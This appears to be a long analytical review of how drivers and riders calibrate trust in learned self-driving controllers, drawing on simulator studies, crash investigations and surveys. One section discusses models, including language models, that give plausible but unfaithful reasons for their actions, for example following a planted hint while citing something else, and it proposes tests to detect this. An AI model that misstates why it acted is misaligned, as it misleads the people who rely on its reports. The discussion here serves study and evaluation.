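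Li and colleagues conclude that the fullest display increased trust, but their questionnaire had no trust scale. It covered usefulness and ease of use. It's also unclear which display people found most useful. According to the discussion, it was the fullest one, but the averages in the results are 3.1 out of 5 with no display, 4.3 with the standard display and 3.6 with the fullest. The abstract gives a 28.5% increase for the fullest display, which doesn't match these averages either.

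Participants' behaviour changed little. About 38% braked at least once with no display or the standard one, and 28% did with the fullest display, but the difference was not significant. The study did not separate needless braking from useful braking. The blue line reached only 10 metres ahead, so at 25 km/h, the car's intended overtaking speed, the driver had less than a second and a half to notice a bad path and react.

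### Proof of safety instead of explanations

Some researchers doubt that passengers need explanations. Li and colleagues describe the view that people can come to trust a system they don't understand through evidence that it is safe and through seeing that others accept it. They cite work in which explanations made no significant difference to whether people trusted an opaque algorithm, and other work in which trust from education and training lasted better than trust from explanations. But they themselves think opaque systems leave drivers passive and inattentive.

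A rider without controls needs safety evidence, specifically the car's failure rate on trips like hers, to decide whether to get in. An explanation of a lane change may make the ride more pleasant, but it adds little to that decision. Kaufman and colleagues' participants did say that the accuracy of explanations mattered more to them than the car's driving ability when they decided whether to rely on the car. But the videos showed only good driving, so participants had no chance to react to bad driving.

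A supervisor would need the evidence broken down by situation, such as failure rates in roadworks, heavy rain and low sun. That would probably help her more than a reason for each action. It would not help in a situation that nobody had thought to count, or when the car has failed to see a child at the kerb.

Explanations also have uses outside the car. Omeiza and colleagues discuss an imagined case in which a driverless car hits a girl named Molly on a road with no witnesses. Investigators would want a record of what the car detected and which rules it applied. Such a record could help engineers fix the fault and make the car more trustworthy, even if no passenger ever sees it.

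### Driving models that write their own reasons

Researchers wrote the spoken messages in these experiments in advance. Some newer driving models produce both the manoeuvre and a written reason for it. One is Alpamayo-R1, which the chipmaker Nvidia published in late 2025.

A model of this kind usually starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of pictures and text. It converts the camera images into lists of numbers and then generates a sentence one piece at a time, each based on the images and the text so far. It also generates a path, which can be a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. The sentence can influence the path only if the model generates the sentence first, because the sentence then becomes part of the input from which the model computes the path.

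The model learns to write reasons from recorded drives in which each manoeuvre is paired with a sentence, such as "slowing because the van ahead is indicating". People, or another language model, write these sentences from the recording. They can only guess what the human driver was reacting to, and they know nothing about what the new network will react to. The model therefore learns to write what an observer would find sensible. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to reward the model when its sentence and its path agree.

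An explanation is *accurate* if it correctly describes the road, and *faithful* if it identifies what led the controller to act. Suppose a car stops at a crossing and displays "Stopping for pedestrian". There is a pedestrian, so the explanation is accurate. But the network may have stopped because the car in front did, and would have driven on if the pedestrian had been there alone, in which case the explanation is not faithful. Kaufman and colleagues varied only accuracy. Their "accurate" explanations matched the scene, but nobody checked them against the workings of a controller.

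### Testing whether a reason is faithful

The most direct test of an explanation is to remove the stated cause and see whether the decision changes, much as Atrey and colleagues altered games to test saliency maps. In a simulator, researchers can delete the pedestrian, change nothing else and run the model again. Suppose they do this in 100 scenes where the model's stated reason for stopping was a pedestrian, and the car now drives on in 40. When they instead delete an irrelevant object from the same scenes, the car drives on in 5. The pedestrian clearly affects the model's decision, but in most of the scenes the car would have stopped anyway.

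This doesn't prove the reason was false in all of those scenes. If a pedestrian and a red light are each enough to make the car stop, it will still stop when only one is removed, so researchers have to remove possible causes together as well as separately. They also have to make the altered scene look natural, since a smudge where the pedestrian was could itself affect the network.

When the model generates its reason before its path, researchers can alter the text instead. They keep the images the same, replace "pedestrian crossing" with "road clear", and let the model compute the path again. If the path hardly changes, the sentence had little to do with the decision. If the car now drives on, the sentence does influence the path, but the model may still be using other information that the sentence leaves out. (Such sensitivity has its own danger, because a badly written sentence could then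 cause a crash.)

Researchers could also plant a cause and check whether the explanation includes it, as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels in Breakout. For example, they could train a driving model on scenes in which a small mark on the image always appears before a stop. If the car then stops for the mark on an empty road and the explanation mentions a pedestrian or a junction, the explanation is unfaithful. In similar tests of text-only language models, researchers put a hint about the answer in the question. The models often followed the hint but gave other reasons for their answer. Driving models may do better or worse, but they learn to write in much the same way.

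Checking whether the sentence agrees with the path is easier than any of these tests, but it does not show whether the sentence gives the real reason for the car's action. A car that stops while displaying "Stopping for pedestrian" passes the check whatever made it stop. Rewarding agreement during training should therefore reduce mistakes such as displaying "Merging right" while the car is braking, but it may not make the stated reasons more faithful.

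### A plausible reason for the wrong behaviour

An unfaithful reason is harder for a driver to notice than an inaccurate one. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. Drivers have an advantage over those non-experts because they can check an explanation against the road. A driver told that the car stopped for a cyclist can see that the cyclist is really a pedestrian, but can't see whether the pedestrian was what made the car stop.

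The car described earlier, which learned to stop at red lights only when the vehicle ahead stops, might also have learned to write reasons. It would then probably display "Stopping for red light", because its training recordings would include that explanation for such stops. Every such message would be accurate, so the driver would seem to have good reason to believe that the car responds to red lights. She might otherwise have stayed unsure and kept her foot near the brake, but the messages make her more likely to be looking elsewhere when the car reaches a red light with no vehicle ahead and doesn't stop.

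An unfaithful reason does less harm if it usually occurs together with the real cause. A car might display "Stopping for red light" when it is actually responding to the vehicle in front. If there is nearly always a vehicle in front, the message predicts the car's behaviour well on most days, and a driver who relies on it will usually be right. Her trust is misplaced only in the rare situations where one cause is present without the other, but she is supervising the car mainly to handle rare situations.

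Drivers can more safely rely on the part of an explanation that states the car's next action than on the part that gives the reason, because they can see a moment later whether the car does what was stated. Drivers can't test the reason, but the manufacturer can, by removing the stated cause and checking whether the car's decision changes. It could publish how often that happens. If the decision changed in 40 of 100 tests, drivers would do better to read "Stopping for pedestrian" as a description of the scene than as a guarantee that the car will stop for the next pedestrian.

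## How well calibrated is trust on public roads?

Learned controllers drive on public roads, some under a driver's supervision and some in driverless taxis. The evidence about trust in these cars comes mostly from video of drivers, crash investigations and opinion polls, which seldom measure calibration directly. It suggests that some drivers who are supposed to supervise rely on the controller too much, and that people who have mostly never ridden in a driverless taxi trust such taxis too little.

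### Which cars have learned to drive

Tesla calls its most advanced driver assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In 2024, the company announced that a neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it.

Tesla also runs self-driving taxis. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. In November, CBT News reported that Tesla had opened Cybercab orders to selected customers, who would own a car without the usual controls for taking over the driving.

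Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports that taxis from Waymo, and from Uber with the British company Wayve, began to appear in London after the city's transport authority licensed them in August 2026. Wayve builds its system around a learned network that drives from camera images. Passengers in any of these taxis have no controls.

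It is less clear how much of this driving comes from reinforcement learning. In 2018, Wayve used it to teach a car to follow a lane, rewarding the car for the distance it covered before its safety driver took over. Waymo researchers reported in 2022 that adding reinforcement learning to imitation made a simulated car fail less often in difficult situations. But these experiments don't show how the companies trained the cars now in service, and Tesla's description of training on video suggests a large role for imitation.

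### A month at the wheel

In a trial published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT filmed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for about a month. Some drove a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

The Institute later followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. The car gave them 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Over the month, the first mild reminders came more often, while the stronger warnings that follow if a driver doesn't respond came less often. The drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the warnings and what response would stop them. This is a kind of calibration to the monitoring system, rather than to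 the controller's ability to drive.

These studies are small, and neither car had a controller like the one in today's FSD. A reminder also didn't always mean the driver was inattentive, because Autopilot judged attention mainly by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. Still, both found that drivers' behaviour changed within weeks, which a simulator session of an hour or two could easily miss.

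### How rare failures weaken supervision

A driver who looks at his phone benefits every time and usually comes to no harm. If he has to take over from the controller once every 10,000 miles and drives 30 miles a day with it on, he will go about 11 months between failures on average. Between failures, watching the road never changes what happens, and he gets no practice at recognising a failure or responding to one.

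A better controller can therefore lead to more crashes if supervision deteriorates faster than the controller improves. The number of failures that nobody catches is the controller's failure rate multiplied by the share that the driver misses. Here are invented figures for three cars:

| | Controller fails | Driver misses | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controller | Once in 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 | One per 100,000 miles |
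| Better controller | Once in 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | One per 50,000 miles |
| Excellent controller | Once in 1,000,000 miles | All of them | One per 1,000,000 miles |

The second controller is 100 times better than the first, but its car is twice as dangerous. To be as safe as the first car, its driver would have to miss no more than one failure in ten. The third car is the safest even though its driver could be asleep. The danger is greatest when a controller is reliable enough that drivers stop watching but still fails too often to drive unsupervised.

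The second driver can misuse his car without overtrusting it. He may correctly expect it to fail once in 10,000 miles and still look away too often, because he is bored or underestimates how fast he would have to react. So an investigator who finds that a driver relied too much on a car has not shown that the driver misjudged how well it drives.

### Two crashes on BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways but requires them to watch the road. It may rely less on machine learning than FSD does, but its driver has the same job. Ford says drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with it in five years, as Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Most of those drivers have probably never seen it drive towards a stopped car without braking.

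Drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes in early 2024, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Both crashes involved Fords using BlueCruise, the company's driver-assistance system. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway and killed that car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit stationary vehicles and killed two people. Neither BlueCruise nor the Fords' drivers braked or steered away. The board also found that the Fords' driver monitoring had missed glances away from the road.

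*Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the San Antonio driver, who was probably distracted by the navigation system, received two alerts to watch the road about 30 seconds before the crash. At over 70 mph, a car covers more than half a mile in that time. The alerts came early enough, but they concerned only the driver's attention and couldn't warn of the stopped car ahead. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and using a phone, so she would have been dangerous in any car. Her crash is weaker evidence about what ordinary drivers believe, although automation may have made it easier for her to keep driving.

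### What NHTSA has found about Tesla's drivers

NHTSA came closer to finding overtrust when it reviewed 956 crashes involving Autopilot and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. But crashes overrepresent drivers who expected too much, so the review can't show how common that mistake was among drivers who didn't crash. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it judged that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

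Tesla had already issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen those controls. By January 2026, it had remedied 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts updated cars and does not measure whether their drivers pay more attention. NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA noted that one part of the remedy, a simpler way to activate Autopilot, was off by default, and that drivers could switch it on and off while driving.

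In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars after reports of offences, such as driving through red lights, while FSD was engaged (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The investigation also covers whether FSD adequately warns drivers of what it is about to do (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

The other investigation, which NHTSA upgraded in March 2026, asks whether FSD can detect when glare, dust or something similar impairs its cameras, and whether it alerts the driver in time to respond. NHTSA had counted nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. We can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes among some 3.2 million cars without knowing how many miles the cars drove in such conditions. But a timely alert would give a supervisor what she needs for good resolution, a cue that the car has become less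 reliable. If the car doesn't detect the glare, it can't give her that cue, and she may have no reason to watch more closely.

Tesla may also have encouraged some of the wrong people to rely on FSD. NHTSA told the company it was concerned that one of Tesla's features would encourage overreliance by promoting FSD to drowsy or otherwise impaired drivers. Tired drivers may well drive better with help, but they are also the least able to supervise FSD.

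News reports give examples of misuse but no rate. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, and the Tesla's driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* cautions that nobody had independently confirmed this. People film sleeping drivers because the sight is unusual, so a count of videos can't show what share of Tesla drivers fall asleep at the wheel.

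A report that automation was engaged in a crash does not prove that the driver relied on it too much, because American reporting rules cover crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and the driver may have taken over by then. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes with such reports, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that investigators confirmed the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD.

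Company statistics can make drivers' trust less well calibrated. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing an investigation by Reuters, accused Tesla of using misleading figures to claim that FSD is far safer than human driving, and warned that such claims may shape how drivers use it. Even correct figures would be easy to misread, because they describe the controller and an attentive human together. They no longer apply to a driver who stops watching because the figures are good.

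### Driverless taxis and their record

A driverless taxi has no human supervisor to complicate its record, so people's beliefs about it are easier to compare with its performance. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 adult US citizens, 65% said it was currently safer to ride in a car driven by an average person, and 7% chose a driverless car. Another 12% saw no difference, and 15% weren't sure. A larger share, 72%, thought their own driving was safer than a driverless car's.

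Waymo's record suggests otherwise. Its cars had about 3 fatal or serious-injury crashes, while average human drivers would be expected to have about 58. An earlier analysis by Waymo staff, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and also found fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The most common answer to YouGov's question is therefore probably wrong for Waymo's cars in the cities where they operate, and the people who gave it undertrust those cars. Many of the 72% may be wrong too, but not necessarily all, since the average driver's record includes drivers who are drunk, tired or speeding.

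YouGov didn't specify which driverless car it meant, which matters a good deal because there is no reason to assume that Tesla's taxis are as safe as Waymo's. Fox 7 Austin's *Poll* reports that Tesla's Robotaxi service had at least 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, according to SAVE-US, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. That is 17.5 per million miles, compared with 1.9 reported crashes per million for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's figures. The comparison is unfair to Tesla, because operators of automated taxis have to report minor bumps that human drivers often don't.

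Austin residents may distinguish between Waymo and Tesla. In the same group's poll, 36% of them considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Yet 73% said Tesla's service should not operate, compared with 60% in Dallas and 65% in Houston. If Waymo's cars are safer than Tesla's, this suggests their trust has good resolution. However, the group was campaigning on the issue, and the poll's wording may have influenced the answers.

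A system with a good overall safety record can also perform poorly in particular situations. In November 2026, CBT News reported that NHTSA had opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed a software fix. Someone who trusts Waymo because it rarely injures anyone may overtrust it near a stopped school bus. NHTSA is also considering a petition about Tesla's taxis (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026), but so far this is only an allegation, supported by three links to videos.

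### Does riding make people comfortable?

Few Americans have experience on which to base their trust in driverless cars. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 5% had ridden in one, while 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable doing so. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

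People who already feel comfortable are more likely to choose to ride, so the gap in Pew's figures, 40% comfortable among riders and 5% among everyone else, could appear even if riding had no effect on comfort. For example, 70 of 1,000 adults might be comfortable with the idea and the other 930 not, with riding changing no one's mind. If 20 of the 70 and 30 of the 930 take a ride, 20 of the 50 riders are comfortable, or 40%. Of the 950 people who haven't ridden, 50 are comfortable, or about 5%.

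Riders differ from other people in ways that riding can't have caused. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 7% had ridden in a self-driving car. The share was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those 65 and older, 10.2% among men and 4.1% among women, and 18.1% among people with graduate degrees. The groups that ride more also tend to be more comfortable with the cars. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders and 21% of others would be comfortable riding alone, and they call experience the strongest predictor of comfort. That may be true, but it doesn't show that riding made people more comfortable.

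In a survey by the market researchers Cox Automotive that asked more directly about change, 83% of riders said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved after riding in one, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*. This makes it more likely that riding has some real effect on people's views. But the survey relied on riders' memory of their earlier views, and it covered only people who had been willing to ride. A study would avoid both problems if it offered free rides to a random half of a sample, then compared everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't.

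Even a real increase in comfort would not show better calibration. By the rule of three, a few faultless rides exclude only very high failure rates. They would reassure people just as much about a taxi ten times more dangerous than Waymo's.

### How many people have ridden?

According to Scripps News, Cox found that 18% of Americans had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's 5%. The expansion of robotaxi services between the two surveys can't account for much of the gap, because YouGov found only 4% in May, close to the results from February and March. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used such a service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

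The mileage also makes 18% hard to believe. America has roughly 270 million adults, so 18% would be nearly 49 million people. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would average less than 6 for each of them, even counting miles driven empty. Almost all of them would have had to ride only once, but some people use these taxis regularly. This is only a rough check, because passengers share cars and other companies have carried people too. At 5%, the average would be about 20 miles per rider, which is more plausible.

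The most likely explanations are the sample and the wording of the question. A survey of car buyers or city residents would include more riders than one of all adults. Some people might also count a ride in a Tesla with a driver, or misread "robotaxi" as any taxi ordered through an app. Such false answers can greatly inflate a small figure. If 5% have ridden and 14% of the others wrongly say yes, the survey will report 18%. Online volunteers are sometimes careless, but YouGov also uses a volunteer panel and got 4%, so this can't be the whole explanation. The news reports give neither Cox's sample nor its exact question, so the cause remains uncertain, but three national surveys found figures between 4% and 7%.

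### Comfort, standards and jobs

Only some of these survey answers can be right or wrong about a car's driving, and only those bear on calibration.

| What the survey asked | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Which is safer to ride in now (YouGov) | 65% an average person's car, 7% a driverless car | A belief about performance, which crash data can test |
| Whether autonomous vehicles are safe (Fox 7 Austin) | 36% yes in Austin | A belief, but with no agreed threshold for "safe" |
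| Comfort with riding (Pew) | 7% very or extremely comfortable | Acceptance |
| Openness to using robotaxis (Scripps News, on Cox) | 55% open | Acceptance |
| Disadvantages of driverless taxis (YouGov) | 59% chose job losses | A belief about the economy |

Comfort depends only partly on beliefs about safety. A nervous flyer may know that planes rarely crash and still dislike flying. Comfort also varies more between countries than the cars do. In YouGov polling across eight countries, reported by Auto Express, 43% of people in Singapore said they would be comfortable in a self-driving car, compared with 20% in Britain. Few people in either country can have based their answer on riding in one.

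People also set different standards for different trips. JD Power (2026) found that 54% had high trust in automated vehicles for errands such as picking up food, but only 31% for transporting children. The car drives equally well on both trips, but people probably accept a higher chance of failure when picking up food, so the difference is not necessarily a sign of poor calibration. Similarly, Cox found that 64% of people who had never ridden would want the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. This measures how safe they require the car to be rather than how safe they think it is. Someone who knew Waymo's exact crash rate could still hold this standard.

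Worries about jobs have even less to do with driving. YouGov found that Americans chose job losses as a disadvantage of driverless cars as often as technical malfunctions. In a University of California, San Diego study of 4,631 US adults, about 85% expected the cars to eliminate jobs, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*. People with more education, higher incomes or more knowledge of the cars were more willing to ride in them, but also more likely to think the technology could disrupt jobs and worsen inequality. Their concern about jobs can't simply be distrust of how the cars drive, so better crash figures would give them little reason to drop it.

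## Do findings from games hold for driving?

Surveys show how people feel about driverless cars, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a particular summary or explanation would help people calibrate their trust. Many of the experiments with learned controllers used games. Whether their results apply to cars depends on which differences between a game and a drive affect trust.

### How the settings differ

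Driving simulators fall between games and public roads, but in some respects they are closer to games.

| | Game studies | Driving simulators | Public roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can lose | Nothing, or a small bonus | Nothing, or part of a fee | Money, health or life |
| How often the user sees a failure | Often several times in an hour | As often as the researchers schedule one | Perhaps once in many months |
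| How soon the user learns the result | Within seconds or minutes | Usually within seconds | At once after a crash, but perhaps never after a near miss |
| What the user knows of the task | Often only the rules and a little practice | Usually years of driving | Usually years of driving |
| Time to intervene | Often unlimited, because the game has stopped | A few seconds, unless the simulation pauses | A few seconds or less |
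| The user's role | Judge, delegator or team-mate | Supervisor or rider | Supervisor, or rider without controls |
| The controller | Usually learned | Usually scripted or hand-written | Largely learned in some newer systems |

How often a controller fails limits what a user can learn from watching it. Someone who watches an agent that fails in one game out of five sees about ten failures in 50 games. A driver whose car needs her to step in once every 10,000 miles has to drive about 100,000 miles to see ten. A game study can test whether an explanation helps people make sense of failures they have seen, but in a car the explanation has to help a driver who has probably seen none.

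Drivers may be better than game players at judging a learned controller because they know the task better. Pac-Man players who understood an agent's strategy still chose the wrong agent, perhaps because they didn't know which strategies score well, but a driver needs no help to see that running a red light is bad. Huang and colleagues say their method of showing critical states requires users who know the task, and they expect people who supervise self-driving cars to qualify. But drivers' experience can also mislead them, because the situations that are hard for a learned controller may not be the ones that are hard for people.

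In the studies of single decisions, people could look at saliency maps and reward bars for as long as they liked, so the results are roughly an upper limit on how much such displays could help a driver with seconds to act. The displays might work as well in a car as in a game if the driver looked at them before setting off.

### What was driving the car?

Not every experiment with an automated car tests a learned controller. Trained policies drove the simulated cars in Huang and colleagues' highway study, two studies by Amitai and her co-authors, and one by Menkes and colleagues. In all four, people judged the car from clips or still pictures and never sat behind a wheel.

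When people did sit in a simulator, the researchers usually decided beforehand what the car would do. Researchers at Ulm replaced one overtake with a malfunction, and Tang and colleagues had the automation miss a hazard in a quarter of its trials. Du and colleagues' car could explain each action seven seconds ahead, presumably because they had planned the events. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, made a car swerve at set points on a motorway. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, used a hand-written route planner and pre-programmed the car's failures. The automated car in Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023), *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, had no controller and replayed a drive that a researcher had recorded. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person does the work that participants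 attribute to a machine.

In six of these ten studies, participants never saw a learned policy make its own mistakes. This matters less for findings about drivers' first reactions, since a driver's reaction to a swerve probably doesn't depend on whether a script or a neural network caused it. But a scripted failure usually has an obvious beginning and end, and researchers often give it a cause that drivers can understand, such as glare. A learned policy's failures may follow no pattern that a driver would recognise. Studies with scripted cars therefore can't show whether drivers would learn where a learned controller is weak, which good resolution requires.

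### When there is more to lose

Higher stakes should change a user's reliance on a controller more than her trust in it. Suppose a driver thinks her car's controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on the next stretch of road, and that she can prevent any failure by watching the road. To watch it she has to pause a film, which she would pay 10p to avoid. If a failure would cost her £20, her expected loss from not watching is 0.001 × £20 = 2p, so she keeps the film on. If it would cost her £1,000, her expected loss is £1, so she watches the road. Her trust is the same in both cases, because she still thinks the controller has a 99.9% chance of succeeding.

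Researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin tested something close to this in virtual reality. Sixty-five people did repairs on an imaginary planet, sometimes half a metre above the ground and sometimes 70 metres up. Before crossing a ramp, they chose a protective coating for it with help from an automated aid. If they chose wrongly, the ramp could break and they would seem to fall. The aid was always right, but participants didn't know that, and the researchers had told them to check its advice.

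Participants felt more at risk at 70 metres, but their trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two heights. Those whose aid gave a complete diagnosis checked it more often at 70 metres, while those whose aid only narrowed down the options checked about equally often at both heights, probably because they couldn't finish the task without checking. Since the aid was equally reliable at both heights, this is roughly how well-calibrated users should behave. However, the aid did not steer anything, and participants were in no real danger of falling.

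Ebinger and colleagues' experiment is closer to driving. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving took three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car, and could watch YouTube on a tablet. The first drive was sunny and the car drove well. On the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and half of the participants' fee supposedly depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full fee. Participants rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7, eight times per drive.

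| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
| Share of looking time spent on the tablet | 42.5% | 27.4% | 0.72 |

The effect size is the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. All three differences are significant (p < 0.001), but the takeover results come from only 34 of the participants and the gaze results from only 33.

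The rain, the drifting and the money all changed together in the experiment, so it shows that drivers respond to a riskier drive, but not that they respond to higher stakes. A car that drifts towards the next lane is driving worse, so drivers should trust it less whatever they stand to lose. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes earlier work in which trust fell more after a car's own errors, such as a sensor fault, than after outside problems, such as roadblocks. If that holds here, the drifting probably lowered trust more than the rain did.

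The high-risk drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, because trust usually rises with use, and the order alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of almost two points. They conclude that drivers responded appropriately. Trust was right to fall, but the study had no success rate for either drive, so we can't judge whether it fell by the right amount.

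The evidence on reliance from other tasks is mixed. Ebinger and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied less on automated suggestions when mistakes had worse consequences, and another in which people did not rely less on navigation advice in riskier situations. They also cite a desktop driving game with burning cars and corpses on the road, in which players took over more often in more extreme situations.

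Stakes may also affect how closely reliance follows trust. In a 2017 experiment, Chancey and colleagues told some participants that poor performance would prolong the session without extra pay. Trust helped explain how readily participants followed an automated system's advice, but only in this group. Participants in many game studies have nothing to lose, so what they say they would delegate may be a poor guide to what they would do in a car. Their beliefs about how often an agent succeeds may be a better guide, if the Berlin result is typical and trust itself changes little with the stakes.

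### A quick recovery from a serious failure

In Ebinger and colleagues' study, the car twice swerved into the next lane, either early or late in the third drive. Trust fell by 31% of its previous level after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. Among the 20 people who experienced the early failures, trust was rising ten seconds after the second one ended, and it recovered fully. They also watched the road more after the failures, but by the end they watched it about as much as at the start.

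Ebinger and colleagues see these changes as a sign of good calibration, and they worry that drivers miss out on the automation's benefits while their trust recovers. The speed of the recovery seems more worrying. After the second early failure, the car drove about 23 km without another, or less than 11 minutes at 130 km/h. By the rule of three, that rules out only failure rates above about one every 8 km. A driver might reasonably think the fault has passed, but she has little evidence that the car is as safe as she believed before it swerved. Trust also recovered quickly in the Ulm simulator, but there the car had detected its own fault and stopped safely.

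### Warnings before the ride

Researchers can also try to make a drive seem riskier by telling people about crashes. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, told some of their 70 participants that self-driving cars have 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. They told a second group that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, and gave a third group no briefing. The first group then trusted automated cars less than the group with no briefing did, and the second group trusted them more.

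Everyone then watched two recordings of real automated cars. In one, the car could not get through a construction zone and its remote support team gave it wrong guidance. In the other, the car made no errors. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.2 to 3.5 after the recording with errors and 5.1 to 5.4 after the other. The briefings no longer made a significant difference to trust.

The questionnaire after each recording asked about trust in that situation, while the earlier one asked about automated cars more generally. Participants may have kept their new opinion of automated cars and reported only that this particular car had driven badly or well. The results therefore don't establish that a single ride outweighs any amount of crash data. If it did, that would be bad for calibration, since people learn much less about a car's failure rate from a ride than from sound statistics.

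### Pong and a highway in one paper

Huang and colleagues tested critical states in Pong and in a highway driving task, but their results don't show that people study a controller more carefully when it drives a car. In Pong, people hardly reacted when a critical state was missing, while on the highway, critical states helped people tell a better policy from a worse one.

The two studies differed in several ways besides the task, any of which could explain the results. Each Pong participant saw at most one hand-built set of states and gave yes-or-no answers about taking over, while each highway participant could compare two trained policies and answered on a five-point scale. The worse highway policy's states gave several clues at once, because some were not really critical and on average they showed simpler traffic. Each Pong group had about 12 people and each highway group 20, so an effect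 of the same size would have been easier to detect in the highway study.

The highway participants were also in much the same position as the Pong participants. Huang and colleagues recruited both groups through the same online service. The highway participants had no car to control and could not be hurt, so even if the two studies had matched in every other way, comparing them would have meant comparing two games.

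### Does trust carry over to other tasks?

A controlled comparison would change only the task. Soh and colleagues came close, although they compared a car with a household robot instead of a game. They recruited 32 people and used the same procedure for both machines. The robot fetched objects or moved around a room. The car, which participants rode in virtual reality, parked or dealt with junctions, roundabouts and merging traffic. Each participant saw two tasks of the same kind, in which the machine either succeeded both times or failed both times. Before and after seeing these tasks, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks.

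With both the household robot and the car, what people saw changed their trust in similar tasks most, but it also changed their trust in tasks of the other kind. After people watched the household robot, their trust in a similar task differed from their trust in the task they had seen by 0.28 points on average, and their trust in a task of the other kind differed by 1.78 points. Trust also carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. After people saw the car succeed, their trust in an easier task was within 1.25 points of their trust in the task they had seen, while the gap for a harder task was 2.43 points.

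This makes sense for a machine whose abilities are like a person's, since someone who can reverse into a tight space can probably park in an empty car park. But a learned controller may behave very differently in two situations that look alike to a person. A viewer who extended her trust in the Amidar agent to a board with one segment already crossed would have been badly wrong. Soh and colleagues programmed the car's successes and failures, so their study shows how trust spreads but not whether it spread to the right tasks.

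Soh and colleagues also compared these ratings with a general trust questionnaire. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.94 for tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those people had seen, but 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of the other kind. A single trust score after a motorway drive is therefore weak evidence of how much a driver would trust the car in a car park. Participants had little to lose in this experiment, but the researchers report that their later work, which used bonuses and penalties, also found that trust carried over between tasks.

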